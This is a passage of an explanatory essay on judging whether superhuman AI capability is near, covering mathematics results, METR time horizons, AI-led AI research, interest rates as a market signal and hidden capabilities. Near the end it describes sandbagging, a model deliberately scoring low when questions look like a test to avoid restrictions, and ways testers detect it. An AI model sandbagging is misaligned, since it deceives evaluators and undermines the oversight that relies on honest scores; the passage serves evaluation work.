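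He gives a good reason to treat this result differently from earlier ones. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance, whereas AI companies could have chosen the earlier famous problems because they happened to be easy for machines. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had reached a similar view after the Navier–Stokes proof. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, he guesses that a model capable of such a proof "will be capable of doing lots of other things".

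Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. An AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, gives three reasons why mathematics might be special. A computer can check a proof, the work needs no physical objects, and AI can learn from an enormous digital library of earlier results. Tao says companies put mathematics ahead of applications that lack one or more of these features. He finds AI inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. He adds that even in mathematics, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive spending on computing.

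Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* ranks fields from deductive to experimental. Theoretical computer science, which is deductive like math, has seen a series of major AI results. In physics, which is more experimental, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists haven't produced one either, so this single failure is weak evidence that AI is worse than physicists.

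Yudkowsky and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He limits his claim to things people can test, and nobody has a reliable test for a good wedding, so failure there would be no evidence against him. Failure in trading wouldn't settle much either, because trading results are noisy and take years to interpret. They mainly disagree about how much of science and AI development counts as testable. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that confirming a correct scientific idea can take decades or even millennia. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old theory did. A program trained to prefer whatever predicted best at the time would have rejected his theory.

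AI development falls between these cases. A researcher can test a change to a small model in hours, but the change may stop helping in a model a thousand times larger, and testing it at that scale can cost millions of dollars.

| What to observe | If the methods carry over | If the ability stays in abstract fields |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a new field that has a fast, reliable test | AI reaches specialist level within months | Progress is slow and expensive, and specialists stay ahead |
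| AI development on a fixed computing budget | Methods that AI invents beat the researchers' own, including in large models | AI writes the code, but people supply most of the improvements |
| Laboratory work in fields with little data | AI needs fewer experiments than specialists for each confirmed result | The savings appear only where large datasets already exist |

Companies choose where to apply their training, so the comparison should use fields that outsiders picked beforehand. It should also report the cost. If every new field requires another billion-dollar effort, the methods carry over, but much more slowly than Yudkowsky fears.

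### Time horizons and where the measurements stop

The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The task length at which the model has a 50% success rate is its "time horizon".

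According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates of the doubling time from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

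A working month is about 160 hours, ten times the March 2026 figure of 16 hours, so reaching it would take 3.3 doublings. If the trend continued, models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by about January 2027 at the faster rate, or April 2027 at the slower one.

METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few long tasks that remain, and one lucky success can add many hours to it. A model rated "at least 16 hours" might have a time horizon of 17 hours or 60. Models released since then exceed that limit, so the public measurements can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down.

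A suite of longer tasks would fix that problem, but it would be expensive because METR would have to pay several skilled people to spend weeks on each task. A month-long horizon also wouldn't show how well AI does research. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a score, whereas the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves which approach to spend six days on, and they chose badly.

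### How much AI research AI already does

AI that could do AI research might also speed up progress in other fields, which is why AI companies' own figures on this get so much attention. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent at most before February 2025. In a September post, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, which is a good reason for an outsider to repeat them.

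OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

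None of these figures measures how fast research is going. By Amdahl's law, even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, Anthropic's research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret because a model can write ten times as much code as the job needs. A better measure would be whether the amount of computing a company needs to train a model of a given ability is falling faster than it did before the company began using AI in its research.

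Faster research can lead to better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues considered in September 2026 whether this feedback sustains itself. That depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining improvements get harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast.

| Work needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third |
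|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much as the last | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.0 months |
| 1.8 times as much as the last | 12 months | 14.4 months | 17.3 months |

In the upper row, each doubling takes less time than the last, as Good imagined. In the lower row, progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research just as much. In both cases, a company could truthfully report that AI was doing more of its research every month. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to see the times between comparable improvements over several rounds and allow for any extra spending on computers.

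### Interest rates as a sign

If powerful AI is near, investors have a strong reason to notice. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors' expectations about AI should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. Both the best and the worst outcome of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, should therefore push real interest rates up. A standard formula in economics sums this up:

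real interest rate ≈ impatience + *θ* × expected growth in consumption

*θ* measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, *θ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is about 3%. If they came to expect growth of 10%, the rate would be about 11%. If they instead expected a 5% chance each year that everybody dies, impatience would rise to about 6% and the rate to about 8%.

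Investors who expect transformative AI sooner than the market does could make money by betting against long-term bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 4%, the bond's price falls by 44%. Chow and colleagues reasoned that if enough investors made such bets, long-term real rates would rise. Those rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

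One objection is that the signal may be small. If investors see only a 20% chance that growth in a given year will be 10% instead of 2%, the interest rate for that year rises by about 1.5 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could raise it as much. So could heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centres, which shows that they expect customers but not necessarily a superintelligence.

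Another objection is that people may want to save more. Somebody who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save, especially if most of the growth goes to people who own AI companies. Money might also hold its value better than the formula assumes. If AI is about to invent treatments that add decades to life, people may save to afford them.

Investors can also be wrong. The Riemann forecasts missed by years, and bond traders are not obviously better at judging AI. Even traders who are right may have trouble profiting. A bet against bonds can lose money for years before it pays off, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in July 2026, weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. A bet that everyone will die is even less useful to a trader, who would have little time to spend the winnings.

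A large worldwide rise in long-term real interest rates, with no obvious cause in government finances, would be worth taking seriously as a sign that these capabilities are near. Low rates are weaker evidence that the capabilities are far off, because rates reflect only what investors expect. Rates also relate to growth in the whole economy, and an AI could outdo every mathematician without changing that growth much.

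### Capabilities that outsiders can't see

All of this evidence could miss a capability that already exists, most simply because companies test models long before they release them. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude. In August, an unreleased version had already improved a long-standing result on the distribution of prime numbers. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was a reasonable reading of the August paper, yet the proof came within three months. The same month, an essay on Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

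A company's best private model could be a few weeks or most of a year ahead of its public one, so an outsider should treat the best public result as a minimum. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by letting outside evaluators test models during training and publish the scores, even if the models stay private.

Commercial secrecy has a similar effect on inventions, since the owner of a manufacturing process often does better by not patenting it. Secrecy is also normal in trading, where a system that earned $50 million a year could easily go unnoticed among thousands of funds. Hiding $25 billion a year would be much harder, because banks, brokers and tax authorities would see the money and rivals would see their own profits fall.

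Publicized profits also need careful interpretation. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, a 55,000-fold gain. Someone making only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. If 200,000 people each started with $35 and bet everything each time until they lost it or reached $1.94 million, three or four could succeed by luck. Few people bet like that, which makes skill more plausible here. But he appears in the report because his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and judging how much the AI contributed would require a record of his individual bets. The same report says the AI company FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June, which is more typical of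 an honest trading record.

A system can also do worse on a test than it is capable of. Often the tester is at fault, for instance by giving it poor instructions or too small a budget. More worryingly, the system might underperform deliberately, which is known as "sandbagging". A model might have learned in training that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions, and might therefore give worse answers when the questions look like a test.

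Testers can look for inconsistent scores. If a model answers 90% of hard chemistry questions but only 40% of easy ones on the same subject, lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the low score. Testers can also disguise the test as ordinary work, or train the model briefly on similar questions with the right answers. A sudden jump in scores after very little training suggests the ability was already there. None of these checks is certain to work on a model that is good at recognising tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one.

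### What "near" would look like

In the table below, "reached" means that an AI working alone reliably does better than the best human institution in the field. "Near" means that only a few identifiable steps remain, but it doesn't imply a date. Those steps might take months in mathematics. In experimental science and trading, the evidence takes years to collect, so an AI could reach the standard well before anyone could show that it had.

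An assessor should not move a field from one column to the next because of a single observation. Each entry applies only if the assessor knows how many attempts there were and how much people helped.

| Field | Not near | Near | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI proves only what a specialist could prove in a few weeks, and fails on hard problems chosen in advance | With an expert steering, AI solves problems that defeated the whole field. Alone, it solves some of those on a list fixed beforehand | Alone, AI solves most of the problems that mathematicians pick as important, explains its methods so that others can use them, and poses questions that others take up |
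| Experimental science | AI's proposals do no better than specialists' when a laboratory tests both without knowing which is which | In several fields, AI needs far fewer experiments for each discovery that other laboratories confirm, while people set the goals and do the unusual lab work | Over several years, AI chooses the problems, directs the experiments and produces more confirmed discoveries per dollar than the best institutes, even where data is scarce |
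| Invention | Most AI-designed inventions are small variations that nobody uses, or people supplied both the problem and the test | Products on sale come from designs that records show AI conceived, and its success rate matches that of a good engineering team | In many industries, AI finds problems worth solving and repeatedly produces inventions worth more, after all costs, than those of the best industrial laboratories |
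| Trading | The profits disappear after subtracting costs and what the market would have earned anyway | An audited account with a strategy fixed in advance reaches a t-statistic of 3 at $1 million, and does so again at $10 million | AI keeps earning a large excess return on billions of dollars for many years, through falling markets as well as rising ones, and nobody overrides its trades |
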